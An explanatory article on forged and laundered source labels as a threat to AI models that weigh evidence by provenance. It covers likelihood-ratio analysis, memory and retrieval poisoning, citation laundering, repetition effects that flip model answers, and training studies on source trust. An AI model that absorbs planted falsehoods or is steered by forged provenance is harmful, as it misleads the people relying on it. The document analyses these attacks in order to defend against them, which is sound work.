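# Forged and laundered provenance as a threat to AI systems that weigh evidence by its source

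## What a source label is and what it is worth

Provenance is where a piece of content came from and what happened to it on the way. Forging or laundering provenance can make a claim appear to come from a better source than it does. Language models read text from sources of very unequal quality and give claims more or less credence depending on their source, a practice called evidence weighting. This is reasonable because some sources are right far more often than others. But someone who can fake a trusted source, or pass a claim through one, can change a model's answer without offering better evidence.

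Suppose a model answers questions about financial markets partly from recent posts on the social network X. An account with no history posts that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has approved exchange-traded funds that hold bitcoin. The model has little reason to change its view, but it has a good reason when the same announcement appears on the SEC's own account minutes later. On 9 January 2024 a false post like this appeared on the SEC's account. According to the agency's *Statement on Unauthorized Access to the SEC's @SECGov X.com Account* (2024), an intruder posted the announcement at 4:11 pm, staff issued a correction through the chairman's account at 4:26, and the hijacked account carried a correction at 4:42. The price of bitcoin rose by more than $1,000 after the false post and fell by more than $2,000 after the correction, according to the US Justice Department, which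 announced a 14-month prison sentence for one of the conspirators.

The two posts could word the claim identically and differ only in their source label, which is anything that indicates to a model where content came from, such as a web address, byline, citation, signature or role tag. A role tag marks the channel through which a stretch of text entered the model's input, such as the developer's instructions, the user's message or a tool's output. Models do react to source labels, and *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster et al., 2026) isolates the effect by giving models conflicting facts that are equally plausible.

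### Forged labels and laundered labels

Forged provenance is a label naming a source that did not produce the content. Examples include the SEC post and the false alarms that reached phones in Russia and Ukraine at the start of November 2026. Kyiv residents received warnings of radiation, a chemical threat and street fighting from Air Alert, an officially supported app that millions of Ukrainians rely on for news of incoming missiles (Antoniuk, *Russian and Ukrainian hackers hijack emergency apps*, 2026). The messages looked genuine and came with the app's familiar voice. In Russia, users of the Emergency Situations Ministry's app received notices of a nuclear launch "across all regions", and the ministry confirmed that hackers had sent them (Meduza, *Emergency alert apps hacked in Russia and Ukraine*, 2026). Antoniuk presents the Russian breach as retaliation for the Ukrainian one, but CNN's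 *Fake warnings of nuclear attack* (2026) left open whether the two were connected. In both cases, the intruders had gained the ability to send messages through the real app.

Laundered provenance is a label that correctly names the last step but hides an untrustworthy origin. If a newspaper prints an anonymous rumour under a reporter's name without saying where it came from, the byline is accurate but readers are misled about the source. The same thing happens in software. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), a study of AI agents that store what they read and rank it by source, considers false content that arrives through a tool the agent trusts. Ranking by source gave no protection when the content inherited the tool's rank.

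The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) distinguishes losing an item's provenance from laundering it. An agent that summarises or reorganises its memory may drop the record of who contributed an item and how. The item is laundered when its altered form appears to have a stronger role than its origin warrants. Even if the claim survives intact, a later component can no longer determine whether it began as a passage from the agent's surroundings, a user's preference, the model's own inference or an authorised policy.

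Published work does not use "forged" and "laundered" consistently. *CiteShade* (2026) uses "citation laundering" for an attack in which a model's answer takes a false claim from one document and cites another, trusted document that contains no evidence for it. Such a citation is a forged label, because the document it names does not contain the claim. The forgery is unusual because the model writes the false label and the attacker never touches the trusted document.

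That oddity is a reason to ask of every label who is able to write it.

| Source label | Who can write it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Name or byline in the text | Anyone who writes the text | Whether the named person had any part in it |
| Web address | Whoever controls the site, and anyone the site allows to post | Whether the site's editors have read the page |
| Citation in a model's answer | The model that writes the answer | Whether the cited document supports the claim |
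| Role tag | The software that assembles the model's input | Where the text was before it entered the channel |
| Digital signature | Whoever holds the secret key | Whether the signed content is true |

Some systems limit the trust level a program can give to what it writes. In the agent memory that *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes, software labels every stored item with a trust level based on the channel it arrived on, and a program that adds an item can claim a level no higher than its own. The paper stresses that the level does not show whether an item is true, since an item from an untrusted channel may be accurate and one from inside the system may be wrong. This means software can assign the level without knowing any facts about the world. It also means the level can only correlate with bad intent, so a defence that relies on it will be incomplete.

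### Retrieval, hashes, signatures and certificates

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers a question using documents fetched for that question. A search component picks the passages that best match the question from a collection of texts, such as a company's files or the open web. The system then adds those passages to the model's input alongside the question, often with a title or web address attached. A good match in subject matter does not show that a passage is true or that its label is accurate, so the model has to do much of the weighing of sources.

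A hash is a short, fixed-length string calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and with a sound method nobody can in practice construct two different files that share one. A reader who already has the correct hash can therefore detect any change to the file, even to a single character. Anyone can calculate a hash, so it doesn't show who made the file.

A valid digital signature shows that somebody with a particular secret key signed this exact content. The signer keeps the secret key and publishes a matching public key. The signer's computer uses the secret key and a hash of the content to produce a code, and anyone can use the public key to check that the code fits the content. The check fails if the content was changed after signing or the code was made without the secret key.

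The public key is only a long number, so a reader needs some reason to connect it with the SEC or a newspaper. A certificate provides one. It is a statement, signed by a third party the reader already trusts (usually a certificate authority), that the key belongs to a particular person, organisation or web address. The reader then depends on the authority to check identities carefully and on the owner to guard the key, because a stolen key makes signatures that pass every mathematical check. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026), which tests methods for establishing where media came from, does not measure forgery by an insider with a compromised key, on the ground that no purely cryptographic defence exists. The remedy for a stolen key is revocation, a separate system for announcing that the key is no longer good, which can help only after someone notices the theft.

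### Calculating the worth of a label

How far a label should move a model's belief is a question in probability, and the standard tool is the likelihood ratio: the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Fenton and Neil (2021), in *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence*, describe it as a measure of probative value, because a higher ratio means a larger rise in belief. The calculation is easiest in odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. Odds of 1 ("even odds") correspond to a belief of 50%, and odds of 9 to a belief of 90%. Bayes' theorem then gives

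posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the prior odds describe belief before the evidence and the posterior odds describe belief after it. For a report that carries a trusted label,

likelihood ratio = a / (b + f)

Here *a* is the chance that a report with this label appears if the claim is true. If the claim is false, *b* is the chance of an honest but mistaken report, and *f* is the added chance of a forged one.

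A careful agency might announce 90% of true claims of some kind (*a* = 0.9) and wrongly announce 1% of false ones (*b* = 0.01). Without forgery, the ratio *a*/*b* is 90, so a reader who starts from even odds should end at 90 to 1, or 98.9% belief. Forgery changes the result as follows.

| Chance of a forged report if the claim is false (*f*) | Likelihood ratio | Correct belief | Belief of a model that assumes no forgery |
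|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| 0.01 | 45 | 97.8% | 98.9% |
| 0.09 | 9 | 90% | 98.9% |
| 0.29 | 3 | 75% | 98.9% |
| 0.89 | 1 | 50% | 98.9% |

In the bottom row the label is worthless, because a report under the agency's name is as likely when the claim is false as when it is true, even though the agency is as honest and careful as in the top row. The right-hand column never changes, because a model that has not detected the forgeries still uses a ratio of 90. At *f* = 0.09 it assigns a probability of 98.9% when the correct figure is 90%. About ten of every hundred claims that reach it this way are false, while its estimate implies about one.

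The same arithmetic applies to DNA evidence. A laboratory may match a suspect to a crime-scene sample that came from someone else, either because the two people share a profile by chance or because the laboratory made an error. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken (2003), in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*, write the likelihood ratio as 1 / (RMP + FPP × (1 − RMP)), where RMP is the probability of a coincidental match and FPP is the probability of a false positive from error. This is close to a/(b+f) with *a* set to 1. If the coincidence rate is one in a billion and the error rate is one in a thousand, the ratio is about a thousand, and the coincidence rate has almost no effect on it.

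Source labels behave the same way. If the agency in the example improved until it never made an honest mistake, so that *b* fell to zero while *f* stayed at 0.09, the ratio would rise only from 9 to 10 and the correct belief from 90% to 90.9%. Once forgery is more common than honest error, making the source more accurate adds very little to the label's value. Thompson and colleagues observed that American courts demanded valid statistics on coincidental matches but had never excluded DNA evidence for lacking statistics on laboratory error. A model that weighs sources by reputation alone makes the same omission. An agency's reputation reflects how often it has been right, which bears on *a* and *b* but not on *f*, because forged reports aren't part of its record.

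It is a mistake to read *f* as the chance that the report in hand is a forgery. Thompson and colleagues call the corresponding error in DNA cases the "false positive fallacy". Suppose police find a suspect by searching a database and have almost no other evidence against him, so the prior odds are 1 to 1,000. A match with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises the odds only to even. The chance that this match is wrong is therefore about one half, even though the laboratory errs only once in a thousand comparisons. Surprising news under an official name similarly starts from low prior odds. If they are 1 to 100, the agency's honest ratio of 90 gives a belief of 47%, and the ratio of 9 gives 8%.

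The value of *f* also varies between claims that carry the same label. Forgers choose what to forge, and they have most to gain from claims that many people are waiting to act on, such as the SEC's decision on bitcoin funds, which the Justice Department described as highly anticipated by the market. An average over an agency's routine announcements would therefore tend to understate *f* for the announcements that matter most.

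The philosopher Fallis (2020) similarly argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* that deepfakes, realistic videos made with machine learning, reduce the amount of information that videos carry to viewers. In the calculation above, this corresponds to the fall in the likelihood ratio as *f* grows. This affects genuine reports too, because a reader who cannot tell them from forgeries must give both the same weight. Harris argues in *Real Fakes* that fakes can undermine warrant, the quality that separates knowledge from a belief that merely happens to be true, even when people keep the true belief. A model that is 98.9% confident in a genuine SEC announcement when forgeries are common is correct but overconfident.

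A missing report can also be evidence. The SEC says it makes its actions public on its website and that its social media posts only amplify what is there. Suppose the website carries 90% of true claims and 1% of false ones. Finding nothing there has a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.99, or about 0.1. If the two channels were otherwise independent, a reader who was 90% confident in the claim after seeing the post on X would drop to about 48%. The drop would be larger if a genuine post would almost never appear before the website entry.

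### Several reports with one origin

Laundering affects a different part of the calculation. Suppose an anonymous account posts a certain kind of claim 30% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. Its ratio is 1.5, which raises a probability of 50% to 60%. If an agency passes on the account's posts without checking them, it is as likely to pass on a false claim as a true one, so its reports on these matters also have a ratio of 1.5. A model given only the agency's name applies the ratio of 90 and arrives at 98.9%.

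Source labels also affect how many reports count as independent evidence. If three independent reports each have a likelihood ratio of 9, their combined ratio is 729, which raises even odds to 99.9%. If all three copy one origin, the combined ratio is still 9 and the correct belief is 90%. A model that treats the copies as separate evidence is wrong in one in ten such cases, although its confidence implies an error rate of about one in 730.

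Goldman's *Experts* (2001) contains the proof, in a discussion of whether a novice faced with two disagreeing experts should side with whichever has more supporters. The philosopher Alvin Goldman begins with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, and with a rumour that a listener hears from a second, third and fourth person who have all uncritically accepted it. He then writes H for the claim and compares the evidence that X believes H with the evidence that X and Y both do. The likelihood ratio for the pair is X's own ratio multiplied by a further one:

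P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

For a blind follower both probabilities are 1, so the extra factor is 1 and Y adds nothing. Goldman shows that the factor is still 1 if Y follows X only 80% of the time, or 40%, so long as the percentage is the same for true and false claims. He calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Someone who copies a reliable guru perfectly is as reliable as the guru but still adds no new evidence.

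A second source, Y, adds evidence to a first source, X, when Y is more likely to agree with X's claim if it is true than if it is false. Suppose a news site checks an agency's reports and repeats 80% of the true ones but only 40% of the false ones. Its repetition of a report doubles the odds that the report is true. From even odds, an agency report with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises belief to 90%, and the site's repetition raises it to 94.7%. Goldman describes two ways Y can be partly independent of X. Y may reach the belief without going through X, as a second eyewitness does. Or Y may start from X's reasons, look for objections that X never considered, and accept the claim only after answering them.

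Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that the principle is not true in general, that Goldman's formal argument needs an illegitimate assumption, and that the guru and the rumour are unconvincing examples. This objection does not affect the example of the three copied reports, which stipulates an equal chance of copying and derives the rest by algebra. It is harder to say how often real repeaters meet that condition. Many people presumably don't pass on rumours they find absurd, and to the extent that their sense of the absurd tracks the truth, their repeating a rumour is weak evidence for it.

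John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, a novice may treat experts' opinions as independent of one another, and so may count the experts on each side. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field are so often influenced by a common third party. His objection applies at least as strongly to a model reading the web, where a dozen pages may all derive from one press release.

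American intelligence agencies ran into both problems over Iraq. Their October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes included a statement that Niger planned to send Iraq several tons of uranium yellowcake. That statement rested mainly on three reports from one foreign intelligence service. The reports did come from that service, so their label correctly identified the last step in the chain. But they were based on documents with false letterheads and signatures, which the International Atomic Energy Agency identified as forgeries when it received copies. The CIA recalled all three reports in April 2003.

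An analyst can sometimes ask for the documents behind a claim, but a model that reads the claim in a summary or a stored memory often has only the wording. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* points out that checking the wording cannot recover provenance that earlier steps discarded. Software therefore has to keep the record of origin when it copies or condenses the text.

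## How training teaches a model to trust some sources more than others

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous collection of documents. After each batch of text, a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. Learning from a Wikipedia article is likely to help the model predict more of the other documents than learning from a post on the anonymous message board 4chan. Nobody gives the model a list of trustworthy sources, but Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) showed in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that a model can pick up a difference of this kind and then learn more from new text that carries the mark of a helpful source. In this effect, which they call implicit meta-learning, ordinary training teaches the model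 something about how to learn, without any algorithm designed for that purpose.

### Two tags and a second round of training

The researchers used meaningless labels to isolate a source's track record from anything else a model might know about it. They gave each of 4,000 famous people a random string as an alias. Each definition opened with one of two tags, also random strings, and linked an alias to a person, for instance "xyz" to Cleopatra. Separate documents held questions and answers that used only the alias, such as a question about what xyz did, with the answer "queen".

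In the first stage, the researchers trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on definitions and questions together. Definitions under one tag always agreed with the answers to the questions, while those under the other tag never did. For example, if a definition under the second tag linked "abc" to Socrates, the answers about abc described someone else. Definitions and questions were in different documents, so a definition could help the model answer a question only if the model stored it and used it later.

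The second stage contained only new definitions, with new aliases and new people. The researchers then asked about the new aliases and counted how many answers matched the definitions. The model did better on people whose definitions carried the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this, since it contained no questions and the model predicted both kinds of definition equally well. The researchers also drew fresh tags and aliases for each of 20 runs, so the difference must come from what the model learned in the first stage. They describe the difference as small but significant, and it widened when they asked directly for the name behind an alias.

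Within the Pythia family, the effect first became noticeable at one billion parameters and grew with model size. The researchers expected this, because the set-up works only if the model already knows certain facts, such as that Socrates did not live in the UK. The trend may therefore reflect greater factual knowledge more than better judgement of sources. The effect also appeared in the larger GPT-Neo models, in Llama 2, and in an image network trained on grids of handwritten digits. It appeared weakly in a tiny model trained from scratch on number puzzles. The evidence from T5, which has a different architecture, is weaker than the main text suggests, because the appendix describes some results as unclear and reports no apparent effect in one experiment.

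One result doesn't fit the idea that the model learned to trust the reliable tag more than an unfamiliar one. The second stage also included definitions under a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on these than on definitions with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this, though the model did better with the reliable tag when they merged the two stages into one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model learns to trust a source less if it has a bad record, but weaker evidence that it learns to trust a source with a good record more than one with no record.

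The cause is also unsettled, and the researchers discuss two mechanisms. The first concerns gradients, the directions in which training pushes the parameters. If a definition and the questions about the same person push in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answers. After the first stage, before the model had seen any of the new definitions, the researchers found that these directions were more closely aligned for definitions with the reliable tag. Training on larger batches, which should weaken the tendency towards alignment, also weakened the effect. But it lowered performance in general, so the test is inconclusive.

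The second possible mechanism is that the model stores definitions differently according to their tag and learns which ones to retrieve. To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict, from the model's internal activity during a question, which tag had introduced the alias. The classifier succeeded when the alias came before the tag but failed when definitions had their usual order of tag, alias, person. The source affected how much the model learned from a definition, but the failure suggests that in the standard set-up the model does not look up the source when it answers. If a trusted source later turned out to be forged, a model like this might be unable to identify the claims it had learned from that source.

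*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets such results as a form of inference in which a source's reliability is a hypothesis that explains why other training data agree or disagree with it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues considered a similar reading, that the tags come to mean "this is true" and "this is false". They found this reading insightful but insufficient, because it would not have let them predict the effect.

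### When the tag is only usually right

In the main experiment, each tag perfectly predicted whether a definition was true. No real source label does this, so the researchers varied how often the tags were right. Let α be the share of definitions under the better tag that are true, and also the share under the worse tag that are false. If each tag has the same number of definitions, the better tag has a likelihood ratio of α / (1 − α). This is 1 when α is 0.5 and 19 when α is 0.95.

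When α was 0.5, the model ignored the tags, as it should. It still absorbed true definitions better than false ones, because the questions and answers in the training data supported the true ones. As α rose, the difference in how well the model absorbed definitions with each tag grew. A label that is often wrong therefore loses its influence on learning, provided the training data contain evidence of its errors. The label would still appear reliable if the forged claims were about matters that nobody else has written about.

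When 95% of the definitions under the better tag were true, the model absorbed the false ones under that tag more than true definitions under the worse tag. It did so even though the training data included five answered questions about each person defined, enough to show which definitions were wrong. A source that is usually right can thus lead a model to absorb a false claim despite direct evidence against it. This is one reason to worry about false text planted on sites that models learn from. The paper adds that widespread conspiracy theories could mislead models in a similar way, because many documents support them and make them look consistent.

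*Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) found another problem in a related experiment, in which an annotation marked the correct option in a question with a set probability. The more reliable the annotation was during training, the more often models followed it and the less accurate they were without it. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, models scored 81–87% after training with an annotation that was right half the time, and 32–41% after training with a more reliable one. The paper suggests that following the annotation may be easier to learn than solving the problem. A model trained this way is poorly prepared for a missing or forged annotation because it is less able to solve the problem itself.

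### Web addresses attached to documents

Random tags are used in experiments, but most text collected from the web comes with a real source label, its address. Developers usually discard the address before training. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) placed the site's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work on unlabelled text. They trained the model to predict only the document, not the domain name.

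A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. An ordinary model scored 55.7% with the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so including the addresses cut the data needed by a third. The researchers had the resources for only one run of each experiment, but they saw gains at four model sizes and on three collections of web text.

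Gao and colleagues also replaced every address with a random string, always using the same string for the same site, and the average was again 56.7%. The familiar name "Wikipedia" therefore contributed nothing measurable, and the labels helped because they grouped documents together. Grouping could help in two ways, which the researchers did not test against each other. The model may learn which groups are useful and give them priority, much as Pythia did with the tags. Or it may only represent the data in a more orderly way, without distinguishing good groups from bad ones.

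*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared three kinds of label for training text: web addresses, scores for educational quality, and categories for topic and format. A model with 1.5 billion parameters that saw full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. The quality scores and categories did not reduce the number of tokens needed. This is puzzling if labels help models learn which text is good, because a quality score is more direct evidence of that than an address is.

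The explanation seems to be that the scores, which had only three levels, were too coarse. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, used unrounded scores that were at least ten times finer, and they sped up training about as much as addresses did. Finer topic labels also helped. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' earlier finding that a freely worded topic for each document worked nearly as well as its address, while the ending of the address alone, such as "org", did worse.

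| What the model saw before each document | Average score on nine tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.7% |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6% |
| Quality score, fine-grained | 47.3% |
| Site name only | 47.2% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| Five blank tokens, the same for every document | 47.1% |

These results come from *Beyond URLs*, and the differences are small. The last row is the hardest to explain in terms of trust, because five blank tokens contain no information about the source yet produced part of the gain. The trained model attended to these tokens differently in good and bad documents, so it had apparently used them to keep its own estimate of quality. Giving the model both addresses and fine-grained scores brought no lasting benefit over giving it only one. Fan and colleagues conclude that they still do not clearly understand why the labels work.

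In their comparison of addresses, scores and categories, Fan and colleagues could not reproduce the gain that Gao's group had reported for its training recipe, perhaps because they used different data, models and tests. Their model trained with addresses beat the ordinary one by about one percentage point when five worked examples preceded each question, but the two were nearly level without the examples.

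In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) generated artificial-language text from 32 combinations of grammatical rules. For some models, they labeled half of the training examples with the combination used. They then gave each model the start of an unlabeled sequence and checked whether it could finish the sequence grammatically. Given five tokens, a model trained without labels succeeded 81% of the time and one trained with full labels never did. Given 25 tokens, they scored 82% and 83%, and a model trained with partial labels scored 88%. Models that had relied on the label were worse at working out from a short passage what kind of text they were reading, but with a longer passage they could recover that information and benefit from it.

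None of this shows that a model believes one site over another. The tests measured general knowledge and reasoning, or the ability to continue a text, and did not require the model to choose between two sites that disagreed. Gao and colleagues did show that an address can change a model's answers. The model scored 60.9% on a test of common sense when a trivia site's address came before the questions, and 53.6% when 4chan's address did. Addresses the researchers made up raised the average over all ten tests by half a point. But the address may only have suggested what sort of text should follow, as the heading "Quiz answers" might, and the model could not check whether the site existed.

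Even the experiment with random tags measured only whether a model answers related questions as if a statement were true, which is narrower than belief. The researchers call this "internalizing" the statement and acknowledge that they have no formal definition of it. They also used only toy datasets. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how models judge the information they are given, describes models trained with source labels as small proofs of concept that lack modern post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. It nevertheless expects more capable models trained this way to learn the skills it tests. Separate tests are needed to show how finished assistants treat labelled sources when answering questions.

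### Storing claims as things that somebody said

In all these experiments the weighting of sources is a by-product of training that nobody specified. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose to build it into the data. Their design, Scientist AI, is a system that estimates how probable statements are and has no goals of its own. Its target is the Bayesian posterior

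P_n(·) = P_0(· | D_n)

where P_0 holds the probabilities before any data and D_n is a dataset of n records. The argument is theoretical, and its main purpose is to show that such a predictor would be unlikely to acquire hidden aims. The part that concerns provenance is the form of the records.

A step called contextualization converts every piece of raw text into one of two forms. Factual form is for direct measurements, the outputs of executed computations and proven statements. Almost everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a named source asserted something, with the place and date. In one of the paper's examples, the Flat Earth Society asserts in its FAQ that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The dataset would record that the society stated this in 2025. Whether the claim is true remains a hidden variable, which the system never observes and has to infer.

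Whenever a record shows that source S asserted X, a component called the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible explanations. The predictor assigns that statement a probability, and training adjusts the probability according to how well the statement helps account for the records as a whole. A round Earth helps explain measurements, photographs and the statements of thousands of people, while a flat Earth explains little besides a flat-Earth society's web page, so the flat-Earth claim should end up with a negligible probability. Because each record keeps its source, the system can weigh sources by reliability. In principle, it could also learn that ten sites had copied one press release, and give them less weight than ten independent reports.

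This design limits the effect of a false claim because the dataset records only that a source made the claim, not that the claim is true. The record "S asserted X" raises the odds of X only by a factor of S's likelihood ratio, which is low for a source such as the anonymous account in the earlier example. The design does not protect against a false record of who spoke. If the dataset attributes the same words to the careful agency, the predictor gives them the agency's full weight, because the mathematics treats the attribution, like every other record, as true.

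The hijacked SEC account shows why the converter's wording matters. If the converter stores the post as "the SEC stated that it had approved the funds", the system must rule out the true explanation, that an intruder wrote the post, because it contradicts a record the system takes as given. If the converter instead stores "the SEC's account displayed this text", the writer's identity becomes another hidden variable, and the later correction counts as evidence about it. The paper's definition requires a named agent, so the converter has to determine who was speaking before the predictor begins. A forged measurement would do even more harm, because a claim stored in factual form is itself accepted as true.

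Bengio and colleagues set out requirements that a converter must meet but leave the algorithm open. They expect occasional errors, and recommend checks on data quality and greater caution in the predictor's answers. Their results require that nobody has selected the data adversarially, and do not cover prompt injection. They argue that the design should still give partial protection, because text that tries to issue commands would enter the data as something that somebody wrote, and a planted falsehood would have to compete with other explanations. They accept that this does not rule out attacks on the converter or systematic corruption of the training data.

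The paper answers several objections to the design, including that many sentences, such as moral judgements and statements of taste, have no agreed truth value. It replies that "A said that torture is wrong" is definitely true or false whatever one thinks about ethics. The predictor can learn from such records, but the paper does not promise that it will converge on moral truth.

A second objection is more serious for a system that has to judge sources. Outside mathematics and the formal sciences, nearly all the data would be communication acts, so the system would rarely see a plain statement of fact. It might then fail to learn what "X is true" means, or come to treat it as "people say X". The paper replies that the required hidden variable gives the system practice at judging truth in every domain. It also argues that a variable with the wrong meaning would fit the evidence as a whole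 badly, because it would have to agree with measurements, contradictions and paraphrases as well as with what people say. This reply assumes that facts usually explain testimony more simply than testimony explains itself. The paper presents that as a premise to test, and suggests asking a trained system about the same claim in both forms to see whether its answers are consistent.

Critics may also object that nobody can compute the exact posterior, and that real data are finite and sometimes adversarial. Bengio and colleagues reply that their accuracy claims hold only in the limit of ample data and computation, and that the system should abstain when its uncertainty is large. On safety, they argue that approximation errors do not by themselves give the predictor a goal of influencing the world. That argument addresses hidden goals but not forged records. The paper defines honesty as reporting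 what the prior and the data support, regardless of the answer's effects, so a predictor trained on false attributions could be honest in this sense and still be confidently wrong.

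## How models weigh labelled sources when they answer

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert asked 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to choose between two named sources that disagreed. They invented both the facts and the sources to keep the models' prior knowledge from affecting the results. They altered one detail at a time, such as a date of birth, in records of 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities. This gave them 7,440 pairs of equally plausible, conflicting records.

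A model saw both records as tables, followed by a question about the disputed detail and two possible answers. In one version the tables had no sources. In the other, each table named a source, such as an invented civil registry or an invented username. The researchers measured the difference:

source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

where A is the answer that the first source supports. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 50% without sources, and 70% when a government agency backs A and a social media user backs the alternative. The score is then 20 points in the agency's favour. The subtraction removes any leaning the model had towards the answer itself. Many models also favour a table because of its position, so the researchers presented every pair in both orders.

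All 13 models gave more weight to a fact with a named source than to one marked as having no source. When both facts had sources, the models overall ranked government first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The overall ranking stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instructions. Most models seldom used the option to decline to answer, although they had little basis for choosing between the conflicting facts.

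All the models also favoured more popular sources. They preferred newspapers with a stated circulation of at least 25,000 to those with 5,000 or fewer, and accounts with at least 1,000 followers to those with fewer than 100. The preference for high circulation disappeared when the researchers presented the same figures as article ID numbers, so the models were not just favouring large numbers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

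The researchers also asked the models which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of the 195 combinations of model and source contrast, the stated judgement favoured the same source as the model's behaviour did, and more strongly, but in 38 it favoured the other source. A model's stated judgement of credibility is therefore an imperfect guide to how it will answer.

This design isolates the effect of a label well, but it cannot show whether the effect is too large or too small. Neither answer is true, so the data cannot show how much more weight a government agency deserves than a newspaper. The models also answered in English with a single letter, without reasoning step by step.

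### Repetition by a weak source

A weak source could reverse the ranking if it appeared twice. The researchers compared one government agency with social media users in three ways and measured how far the average preference moved from its level in a one-against-one comparison.

| Support for the social media answer | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate table | 33.9 points |
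| Two users, named together above one table | 6.2 points |
| One user, with the same table printed twice | 30.0 points |

The evidence is the same in the first two rows, since two accounts support the users' answer in both. Only the number of times the text appears differs, yet the models switched to the users' answer in the first row and stayed with the agency's in the second. In the third row, only one account supports the users' answer. By Goldman's calculation, a second copy from the same account has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should change nothing, but it moved the models nearly as far as a second account did. The researchers compare this to the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as more accurate if they have encountered it before.

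Instructing the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition reduced the problem, but in most cases did not restore the original ranking. The researchers therefore tried fine-tuning, a short course of further training. They kept one copy of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, unchanged as a "teacher" and trained a second copy, the "student", to minimise

0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

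Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The teacher always receives the prompt without repetition. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's, and the second trains the student to give the same answer when a table appears twice.

The training used newspapers and private individuals, and the test used government agencies and social media users. Fine-tuning, combined with an instruction to assess credibility, cut the effect of repeating an unsourced fact that conflicted with one from a government source from 45.9 points to 9.6, a reduction of 79.2%. Without repetition, the model kept 72.5% of its preference for the government source, which fell from 29.6 points to 21.5. When government and social media sources conflicted, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, while the preference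 for government rose from 3.4 to 9.1.

The remedy has been shown to work only in one small model reading neat tables, where software could have deleted the duplicates instead. The researchers reply that removing duplicates is harder in real collections, and that doing so without regard to source would be inappropriate. The training examples also contained copies but no independent confirmations. After training, two users with separate tables had an effect closer to that of two users sharing one. A model trained this way might undervalue real corroboration, which the experiment did not test.

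### Recognising the better source and acting on it

*The SMeL Test* gave models documents in the style of particular websites, each with a web address, and told them to disregard untrustworthy ones. In the first task, the question was about an invented agency or event, and only an unreliable document, such as a piece of fan fiction, contained an answer, so the correct response was to decline. GPT-4o, o4-mini and o3 repeated the unreliable answer more than 95% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the type of document.

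The same models did much better in the second task, where an encyclopedia or a respected newspaper contradicted the weak source. The error rate of o3 was 8% or less in all but one of the 12 pairings, and GPT-4o's ranged from 10% to 34%. This task only required the models to rank two documents, whereas they failed when they had to recognize that the one available source was too weak to use and decline to answer. They also did poorly when summarizing a good source and a bad one together. In these summaries, o3 included the bad source's fact in 41% to 87% of cases.

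Some models identified a source as weak but used it anyway. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, wrote early in its reasoning that fan fiction was not factual, then included a detail from the story in its summary. These models date from 2024 and 2025, but some newer ones still identify a better source without relying on it.

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) measured the gap in 13 models. They described two sources that disagreed and gave each a record of how often its past reports had proved correct. In separate requests, they asked each model which source had the better record and which answer the model supported. They swapped the two records and measured how far the model's choices moved. They also varied whether reports rested on independent evidence or shared an origin.

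| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of exchanging the records | Effect of independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 0.7 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points | 26.9 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points | 18.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points | 55 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points | 70.2 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 0.4 points |

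All six models could tell which source had the better record, but when the records changed, Qwen3.8-27B's choices stayed the same, while GPT-6 Sol's reversed completely. GPT-5.4 responded far more to the independence of the evidence than to the sources' records. GPT-6 Sol responded far more to the records, perhaps because nothing else can affect a model's choice if it always follows the better record.

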